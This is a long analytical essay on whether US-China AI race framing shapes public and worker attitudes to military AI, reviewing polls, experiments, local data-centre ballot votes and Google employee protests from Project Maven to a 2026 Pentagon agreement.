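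Security concerns led the Trump administration to add back a check on AI models that it had earlier removed. Biden's 2023 executive order had told officials to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to submit such models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. The government now wants time to examine models before their public release, but Hegseth also wants the military to have them within 30 days afterward.

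These restrictions don't help a company that wants to refuse military work. They govern who may obtain a model, while "any lawful use" governs what the military may do with it, and both shift decisions from the company to the government. Accounts differ on how far that shift has gone. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organizations got the newest models, but a White House official said the administration did not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework by then, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

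## Experiments and polls: does the race message persuade the public?

Securitization theory holds that a claim of threat succeeds only if an audience accepts it. Voters may not be the audience that decides a Pentagon contract, but they are the easiest one to study. Experiments are better evidence of persuasion than polls, because researchers randomly choose who sees a message and can attribute a difference in answers to it. A poll shows only how people answered one wording at one time.

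### An early experiment on the arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested whether short news articles changed the views of 2,000 American adults. They began by telling everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing further. Each of the other participants read one of these articles:

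- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation.

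The article calling for investment and the one quoting Hawking had little effect. Musk's warning lowered agreement with military investment by what Zhang and Dafoe call 27%, but they don't explain what this is a percentage of. The survey used five-point scales for other questions, so the figure probably means 0.27 of a point, about a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring answers, and doesn't mean that 27% of people changed their minds.

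The experiment can't show whether the race frame persuades people, because all participants, including the control group, had just read that a race was under way. The statement about investment also mentioned falling behind China. The nationalist article may have failed because it repeated what participants had already been told, or because it was unpersuasive. The experiment does show that talk of a race can reduce support for military AI if the speaker presents the race itself as the danger.

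### When a rival is building the weapon

Questions that mention another country's weapons shift opinion much more. In 2018 Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked adult internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare. Thirty per cent said yes, 39% said no and 32% were unsure. When asked the same question on the assumption that adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45% said yes, 25% said no and 30% didn't know. Almost all of the 15-point rise in support came from a fall in "no" answers.

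Gallup found a similar pattern in spring 2025, when 48% of Americans opposed their country developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that support rose to 53% if another country was working on them, and that strong support rose from 12% to 25%. Although the headline names China, Axios describes the question as being about "another country". The poll therefore measures the reaction to foreign weapons in general, and the reaction to Chinese weapons might have been larger or smaller.

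An experiment with 2,500 Americans gives firmer evidence. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when participants learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. They conclude that worries about security can override opposition to weapons that many people regard as taboo. This explains the effect of allies less well, since an ally's weapons aren't much of a threat. That effect looks more like the replaceability argument, that one country's restraint may seem pointless if everyone is building these weapons. Competition from other countries did not, however, reduce support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

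Rivalry is only one way to make a weapon look necessary. In Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote that support for autonomous weapons rises when they are described as more necessary, in any of several senses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports a 2015 American experiment in which support was 61% when the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were offensive and no more effective. That 20-point difference is larger than the one Brookings found and has nothing to do with a race. But the descriptions changed both the weapons' purpose and their effectiveness, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

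The kind of enemy seems to matter less. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Some participants read about a terrorist group and others about an aggressive state, but their support for using autonomous weapons did not differ significantly. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, and its effect was similar in all four countries. These results don't contradict the American ones, because every participant had an enemy to think about. They suggest that citing a hostile state is no more persuasive than citing a terrorist group, and that evidence about errors can change opinion even during a conflict.

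These results don't prove that anyone was misled. Whether an adversary has a weapon is relevant to deciding whether to build one, so people who change their answer when they learn that it does may be reasoning well. The studies didn't test whether people would react the same way to an accurate account of the rival's programme as to an exaggerated one.

### Foreign technology and rules for AI

*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* reports experiments on techno-nationalism, the habit of treating technology as a matter of national standing. The researchers found that signals of threat made participants feel less positive about a foreign AI system. In a further experiment, they attributed the same model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. They conclude that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as by what it can do.

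Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked 199 Americans in a pilot study whether the government should restrict or encourage the use of a technology. Ratings averaged 3.5 for domestic technology and 2.6 for the most advanced technology from a competitor, against an overall average of about 3. Technology from friendly countries also had a higher average rating than technology from competitors, but the regression coefficient for friendly countries has the opposite sign. The pilot was too small to establish whether people object to rivals in particular or to foreign technology in general. An American who distrusts a Chinese chatbot also doesn't necessarily want the Pentagon to have unrestricted use of an American one.

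Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment on the rules for AI, surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal gave priority to either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, which is known as a conjoint design and lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Before each topic, participants read a balanced account of the benefits and risks.

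Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, where 50% would mean the feature made no difference. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was just as clear for warfare as for the workplace, and it was among the strongest in the United States. In China the estimate also favored safety but wasn't statistically significant.

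Two results are less helpful to people who want companies to refuse military work. Participants preferred government authority over company self-regulation for AI in warfare, although the authority to regulate a company isn't the same as the power to make it sell. Participants with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than other participants. Most of the officials and executives who negotiate contracts come from that group.

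Participants in most countries favoured international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that these two exceptions reflect the countries' competitive positions. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary whether a proposal mentioned a rival.

### Polls about refusal

None of these experiments directly tests refusal of military use. Pollsters asked about it in early 2026, during the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, but they didn't compare a question that mentioned a rival with one that didn't. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, commissioned the Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults reported in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). YouGov (2026) ran its poll for *The Economist*. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters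 for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), which names no outside client.

| Poll | Alternative to letting the company set limits | Back the company | Back the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | Companies must give the military full access to ensure national security | 53% | 29% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | The military can use AI tools any way it wants | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | The military can use any important American technology, or the two sides compromise (23%) | 42% | 17% |

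In each poll, more respondents sided with the company than with the military. ITIF's question gave national security as a reason for full access and YouGov's gave no reason, yet the military's share was only four points higher in the ITIF poll. Comparisons between pollsters are rough, but the national security argument doesn't seem overwhelmingly persuasive. Demand Progress, a campaign group, released a Data for Progress poll in which 53% of voters said the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations. The group opposes such compulsion, which is a reason for caution, but its figure is close to ITIF's.

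Responses differed sharply by party. In the YouGov poll, Democrats backed the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans backed the military by 47% to 24%. Change Research then described the actual dispute and named the two sides, including Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. We can't tell from these polls whether Republicans found the security argument more convincing or sided with their party's administration.

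Naming specific limits may also have made Republicans more willing to let companies set them. When ITIF's question gave domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples, 43% of Republicans said companies should be allowed to restrict such uses. Only 24% supported allowing restrictions in response to YouGov's shorter question about military use. The dispute escalated in the days between the two polls, which may also explain some of the difference.

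Change Research also invited comments, in which Trump voters commonly argued that a company that takes government money should let the government use its product freely. One voter compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer forbidding customers to use its forks right-handed. This objection is about contracts and doesn't depend on competition with China.

Many of these opinions are probably not firm, and a determined campaign could still shift them in either direction. In ITIF's poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and 30% were unsure what they thought of supply-chain risk designations.

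Researchers could run the missing experiment inexpensively. They could describe a company that declines to supply autonomous weapons, tell half of the participants that China is building similar ones, and ask everyone whether the company should be free to refuse. With about 170 people per group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 53% to 38%, which is as large as the shift Brookings found. They would need about 1,600 per group to have the same chance of detecting a five-point drop. The experiment would cover only the public, and engineers or procurement officials might respond differently.

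### Leading China and regulating AI

Polls on the AI race appear to disagree. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% chose 6 or higher and 37% chose 10. RAND takes this as a "resounding yes" to whether the public shares the White House's view that America must win. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the American government, paid for the study from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

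Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) appears to show much less support for leading the race than RAND found. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults that June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. The first two groups add up to 77%, close to RAND's 72%, and the 43% who gave the strongest answers isn't far from RAND's 37%. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from which answers each organization counted in its headline figure.

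Neither question mentioned a trade-off between leading and other goals. A 2025 Gallup survey did. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded and that wants America to win the technological competition with China. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. At least 59% must therefore have held both views (79 + 80 − 100). Among Republicans, 79% wanted to keep the rules. The sponsor favours American leadership, so it had little reason to design a question that made speed look unpopular.

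People can support slower AI development without expecting to lose the race, so a stricter test is whether they still support regulation when the question mentions falling behind China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if this might cede the lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In an earlier survey by the same firm, a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters evidently wanted both, but most chose stricter rules when they had to pick.

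| What the question asked | Answer |
|---|---|
| How important is it for the US to lead? (RAND) | 72% chose 6 or higher out of 10 |
| How important is it for the US to lead? (Pew Research Center) | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? (Vigers and Lall) | 80% yes, 9% preferred speed |
| Stricter rules even if China might take the lead? (Swartz) | A majority yes |

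Mentioning China can weaken support for AI restrictions without reversing it. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, while 19% preferred policies that allow it. The group reports that the prospect of China becoming the world leader "can soften support for restrictions", but that rapid development remained a minority position.

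Sponsors with the opposite interest report similar results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants copyright protection from AI companies. More respondents supported AI guardrails than agreed that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Unlike Change Research's options, the two statements didn't compete with each other, so the ranking can't show which goal people would give up for the other.

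ITIF also polled people on what the United States should do about AI-controlled weapons. It found that 21% wanted to develop and deploy them and another 49% wanted to research them without deploying them, so 70% supported at least research. A separate statement said the country should research and develop such weapons, even without deploying them, to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them, and 71% agreed. Mentioning enemies seems to have added almost no support, perhaps because most people already accepted research.

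#### Does worry about China lead people to reject oversight?

In RAND's survey, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), 78% of respondents rated monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher out of 10, slightly more than gave that rating to American leadership. When asked whom they would trust to manage such systems, more people chose multinational or public-private partnerships than chose the American government or private firms, but the most common single answer was "none of the above".

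Sargent and his co-authors then estimated how people's other views predicted this choice. Each additional point of concern about Chinese leadership raised the odds of choosing the American government over "none of the above" by about 14%, and private firms by about 11%. It had no effect on the odds of saying that no oversight was necessary. But people who placed more value on American leadership were more likely to pick every option, including no oversight.

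The race message often includes the claim that America is behind or about to fall behind. Many Americans already believe this. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was, although most estimates of computing capacity and investment put the United States well ahead. But the belief that America is behind doesn't seem to be why people want it to lead. Women were more likely than men to say that China was ahead (41% against 31%), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (36% against 50%). RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership without being more worried about China. They may want America to lead more for the benefits of the technology than to beat anyone.

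### Nine countries, six military uses

The most detailed survey on military AI, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked 9,000 people about specific uses, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Ipsos collected the answers online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, and a Bavarian public research institute funded the work. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction.

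Participants rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Half the uses involved lethal force. Within each half, the uses ranged from giving advice to acting without a human. The average ratings in four of the countries show the pattern:

| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
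| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identify potential targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

Fully autonomous lethal force was the least accepted use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in Britain. (The paper once misstates the midpoint as 3.5.) The item described a defence system on a battlefield, and an offensive weapon might well have scored lower. Support for all six uses was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe.

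Many people who oppose autonomous killing in principle seem to accept a version of it in practice. Germans gave an average of 6.17 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, but still rated the autonomous defence system at 4.15. A pollster's account of German opinion on autonomous weapons could therefore differ greatly depending on which figure it used.

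#### What predicts support

Jungherr and his co-authors combined the six ratings into one score and estimated how it varied with people's other attitudes, holding age, gender, education and the remaining attitudes constant. Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor. Someone who scored one point higher on it was 0.45 points more supportive of military AI on average. The same difference in hawkishness, the readiness to accept military force, was associated with 0.17 points more support. Principled opposition to autonomous killing had no clear association with the combined score (−0.01), though it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

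This suggests that the public could tolerate much military AI and still support a company that refuses one use. Anthropic refused fully autonomous weapons, the use with the least support in this survey. Refusing all military work, as Google employees demanded over Project Maven, would rule out uses that most people find acceptable.

People who saw AI as riskier were more supportive, which the researchers had not expected. A one-point rise in perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support. One explanation they offer is based on the security dilemma. People who think AI is dangerous, and who expect other states to use it, may want their own army to have it too. If so, warnings about AI could strengthen the race frame. The researchers also suggest that some people regard AI as important, and so rate both its dangers and its promise highly.

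The security explanation is weaker than it seems because none of the questions about risk mentioned foreign armies. They covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers for almost any statement. That habit could also explain why confidence in international rules was associated with more support for military AI, again contrary to the researchers' prediction. A single survey isn't enough to decide between these explanations, and Jungherr's team says that its design doesn't allow causal claims.

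Respondents also said how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. Trust in China had no clear link to support for military AI in any country, including the United States, where one would expect people who distrusted China to be more supportive if rivalry with China drove opinion. People who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, which suggests that a nearby war may matter more than distant technological competition. Even in those countries, a one-point difference in trust went with a difference of only about 0.05 points in support.

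Many participants skipped questions. For example, only 567 of the 1,000 French respondents rated all six uses. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Those who skipped questions may have had no opinion, and a simple message about a race could influence them most.

### Votes against data centres

Poll answers commit people to nothing, so votes are useful additional evidence. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided local measures on data centres, which President Trump and his predecessor had both described as important to national security. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one.

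Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and Defiance were among the towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua and Urbana banned them altogether. In Illinois, voters went against data centres on all seven questions, though some were only advisory.

Voters' reasons for opposing data centers were mostly local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had campaigned on these issues for years. The national case for building AI infrastructure did not outweigh these concerns for most local voters.

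Campaigners are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the 41 local votes aren't a representative sample of the country. But opposition in Ohio extended well beyond those towns, as 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres in a Bowling Green State University poll the month before. Many of them may still want America to lead in AI, provided the data centres are built elsewhere. The votes are better evidence about the infrastructure frame than about the race frame, and none of them involved giving up a military capability. A resident who votes against a data centre avoids a higher electricity bill, whereas a company's refusal to supply autonomous weapons would mostly benefit strangers.

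## AI workers: surveys, petitions and resignations

The engineers and researchers who build military AI can stop working, while voters can only express a view on it. Managers have reason to listen to these workers because the best of them are hard to replace. Google employees have twice tried to use this power against Pentagon work. In 2018 the company gave up the contract they objected to, but in 2026 it signed a much broader one despite their objections.

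### Project Maven

Bob Work, who later criticized Google for leaving Project Maven, set the project up in April 2017 as deputy defense secretary. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's software flagged objects such as vehicles, buildings and people for an analyst to check. Google supplied machine-learning tools and engineering help. Its managers told employees that the work was "non-offensive" and worth about $9 million, but internal emails that reached the press showed that some executives expected as much as $250 million a year.

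Many employees learned about the contract only in early 2018. They objected that flagging a person in a video can be the first step towards attacking them, and that Google would have no control over what the military did next. Thousands signed the letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and about a dozen people had resigned by mid-May. Some who left also complained that executives had become less open with staff. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that Google would not seek a new contract when the existing one expired in 2019.

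Work's remarks about Google's Beijing centre suggested that the company held the Pentagon to a stricter standard than China. But Google's staff were evidently willing to protest against helping either government. In August 2018 about 1,400 of them signed a letter demanding answers about Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China, though they may not have been the same employees who protested against work for the Pentagon.

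The defence supplier Palantir took over much of Google's part in Maven, as critics of the protest had predicted another company would. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version of the system. American forces used Maven that year to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, so the protesters were right that sorting video would lead to choosing targets. The protest ended Google's involvement, as the letter asked, but didn't stop the project.

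### What researchers say they would do

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about military work for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent was shown two of three possible uses of AI by their own country's armed forces or intelligence agencies, and rated their support for other researchers working on each one from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

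| Use | Average answer | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Most of these researchers therefore objected to a particular kind of military work, and on average they slightly favoured helping the army to store and transport supplies. Among those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid it if their organization took it up, and 42% (31% of everyone who answered the question) said they would resign or threaten to.

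Among respondents, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract and 9% opposed it. The question mentioned the employees' ethical concerns but included no argument for the project, so the result probably overstates the support Google would have had after a full debate.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 AI issues over the next ten years. Reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China came last, at 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 3, whereas the American public had rated it 2.52 a year earlier. The researchers surveyed may have doubted that companies and governments could do much about it. Someone who wants America to win might also give a low rating, so the result shows little interest in the rivalry but not necessarily opposition to it. Respondents working in the United States also trusted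 the American military much less than the public did (0.73 against 1.56 out of 3), so the Pentagon would be poorly placed to convince them that competition with China matters.

These answers are old and hypothetical. Four-fifths of respondents worked in universities, where refusing a Pentagon contract usually has milder consequences than at a company that wants one. They also answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may have changed some minds about weapons.

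### Students looking for work

Job applications are better evidence of behaviour. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Its main results cover the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. Of these, 70% had applied to at least one of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Across the full sample, pay ranked first and ethical concerns last among six considerations in choosing a job.

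Of the 90 respondents, 80 said how they felt about the military using their work. About 48% had no concern, a larger share than for any of the four other problems in the survey, such as invading people's privacy. Another 30% were concerned or strongly concerned, but only 17% thought most graduates looking for jobs were. That misperception could weaken protests, because people who think few colleagues agree with them have less reason to start a petition.

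The gap between what the students said and what they did is smaller than it first appears. Only the strongest of the four answers, which about ten people chose, ruled out applying to any company with military contracts. Students who chose the second-strongest answer promised to avoid teams that might contribute to military work, so they could apply to another part of Google without breaking that promise. When Abdalla and colleagues found a possible conflict, they asked whether the applicant knew about the company's military contracts. Only 12 of the final-year students and recent graduates answered that question, and six of them hadn't known.

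Students concerned about military use mostly said that their view depended on their team's work, and one would have felt differently if the company "directly developed arms". Across all the ethical issues, students cited pay, prestige and the shortage of jobs. One would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Others said that the company would hire someone else, which is the replaceability argument again, with another job applicant as the substitute instead of another supplier or China.

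Some students wanted to do defence work. One wrote, "It would be an honor to serve my country through my work", and another expected it to feel patriotic and fulfilling. Americans expressed such views more often than Canadians. Abdalla and colleagues attribute these views partly to Hollywood films and military displays at sports events, but a student can also conclude that a country needs defending without seeing either. No student they quote gives a race with China as a reason for working with the military.

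### The protests of 2026

The second campaign at Google began with immigration enforcement. After federal officers killed two people in January 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He turned to military AI in February, when the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, but Turner was a participant and Google has its own view.

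Turner thought that a petition alone would fail, because Google had already ignored a large one about immigration work. He also thought that the company could withstand losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few stars. However, management could offer the most senior members of a group of stars large bonuses to stay, and once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. Turner therefore looked for one person whose departure would hurt Google enough by itself. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on the Gemini models, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

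About 250 people in Google's AI research divisions signed a petition asking Dean to act. Turner also wrote a 25-page counter-offer for Google to make to the Pentagon. It ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-seat review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Turner gave the cloud division two of the seats and limited any delay to ten days to make the proposal easier for managers to accept.

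Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic but did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner never heard their assessment. In late April, Turner and more than 600 colleagues signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI work. Turner would have preferred a narrower demand but thought this one was better than none. Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon anyway, and Turner learned of it from a group chat.

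Turner left and had no job when he published his essay on 15 July. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Android, Google's phone software, also resigned over the agreement. In June, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had left over the Pentagon contracts.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped working in April by taking sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October. Her objections had started with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. She had been developing AI to route electricity more efficiently, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She had no military project to refuse, and left because of what other people might do with the company's technology.

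Dean left in August, but his departure is weak evidence of refusal. Turner added a note crediting him with honouring his pledge, while admitting that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported it alongside Hassabis's move from chief executive to chairman, and the problems named in her title could also explain why Dean left.

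Three people are known to have resigned in protest, far fewer than the 2019 survey might have led managers to expect. But the survey asked about an employer that had decided to research autonomous weapons, whereas Google had agreed to supply a general-purpose model without binding limits. Turner argues that staying at Google under those terms amounts to supporting such weapons. An employee who had signed the 2018 pledge could reasonably answer that permitting a use is different from working on it, though that answer would be much weaker if the Pentagon used Gemini in an autonomous weapon.

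### The China argument inside Google

Google's managers openly used the race framing when they dropped the company's pledge not to build AI for weapons. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 post explaining the change, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Turner reports that Hassabis also defended military work to employees, saying Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail.

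Hassabis also told employees that Google's principles had not really changed, because the company still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. He preferred to influence decisions from within, and doubted that a formal ethics board would "do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. An internal review can evidently block a recognizable weapons project, but it is less useful when the customer can choose the uses later and keep them secret.

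Turner replies to the China argument that even if democracies would lose to authoritarian states without autonomous weapons, Google could supply AI for the uses that help democracies compete and refuse the others. The need to work with the Pentagon doesn't by itself justify accepting all of its terms. This is a good objection to how Hassabis used the argument, but it doesn't settle what Google should have done. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would still have supplied its models. Google probably had to choose between the Pentagon's terms and no deal.

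Other workers rejected the framing itself. In her resignation letter, Liguori called the race to deploy AI agents in present conditions "a terrible idea". For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed organizers in London who worried about authoritarian governments having AI and counted the American government among them. An American lead would not reassure someone with that view. Many DeepMind employees aren't American, so an appeal to American leadership may persuade them less than it would a mostly American workforce.

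These accounts show little sign that talk of China changed workers' minds. An internal message in which Turner urged the industry to stand with Anthropic drew more than 125 heart reactions. If the arms-race framing weakened refusal at Google, it more likely did so by giving managers a respectable reason to overrule workers' objections. Hassabis's public statements do not show whether that reason persuaded him or he adopted it because Google already wanted the contracts.

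### Why the second protest failed

Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the start of 2026. The share who signed each year's main letter fell from nearly 5% to about 0.3%.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | About 4,000 | More than 600 |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Main demand | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Refuse classified AI work |
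| Known resignations in protest | About a dozen | Three |
| Outcome | Google let the contract expire | Google signed the agreement |

Opinion changed less than the fall in signatures suggests. Employees had about two months in 2018 to collect names before Google made its decision, while news of the 2026 agreement broke almost as soon as the letter reached Pichai. The earlier protesters also asked Google to give up less. Maven was one small contract, but refusing all classified work in 2026 would have closed off a growing market and risked the kind of retaliation that Anthropic had just suffered. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration explains much of the silence among senior people in AI, and he warned colleagues that Google's government contracts and antitrust cases made it vulnerable.

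Another explanation is the weaker job market, which employees blame for their loss of influence. This fits the students, who are anxious about finding any job, better than it fits leading AI researchers. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, and Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. People with such options can afford to resign, but they may also have shares and well-paid positions to lose.

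Management has also become stricter. Google dismissed about 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that a senior manager refused Liguori's request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. When she posted news articles containing the word "genocide" on internal channels, Google deleted them under a rule against aggressive language. An employer can have legitimate reasons to keep a bitter dispute out of work channels, but employees also use those channels to find out who agrees with them. Her contract barred her for life from disparaging the company. After she publicly broke that clause, a Google executive told British staff in November that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticized Google.

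Secrecy and the nature of the product probably matter more than either of these. Maven was a distinct project that needed particular engineers. In early 2018 nine engineers also refused to build an "air gap", which would isolate Google's cloud from other networks and was required for sensitive military work. Google has since built such systems, so it no longer needs those engineers' consent. Turner believes that Gemini now runs on military servers with no connection to Google's own. If so, employees can't see what the Pentagon does with it, and petitioners can't cite a particular strike or surveillance programme. These obstacles would make refusal harder even without arguments about competition with China.

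The Maven protest had one lasting effect. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had left the project in 2018. According to a passage Turner quotes, Google employees' support for Anthropic added to the officials' worries. A customer that fears losing a supplier may choose another, which gives workers some influence. It may also insist on a contract that makes withdrawal harder.

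### A union and a right to refuse

DeepMind workers in London have tried to regain influence by unionizing. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognize the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes a CWU statement that the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that they also asked Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind backed the bid, but the rest of the staff had not voted and the figure doesn't show how many members there were.

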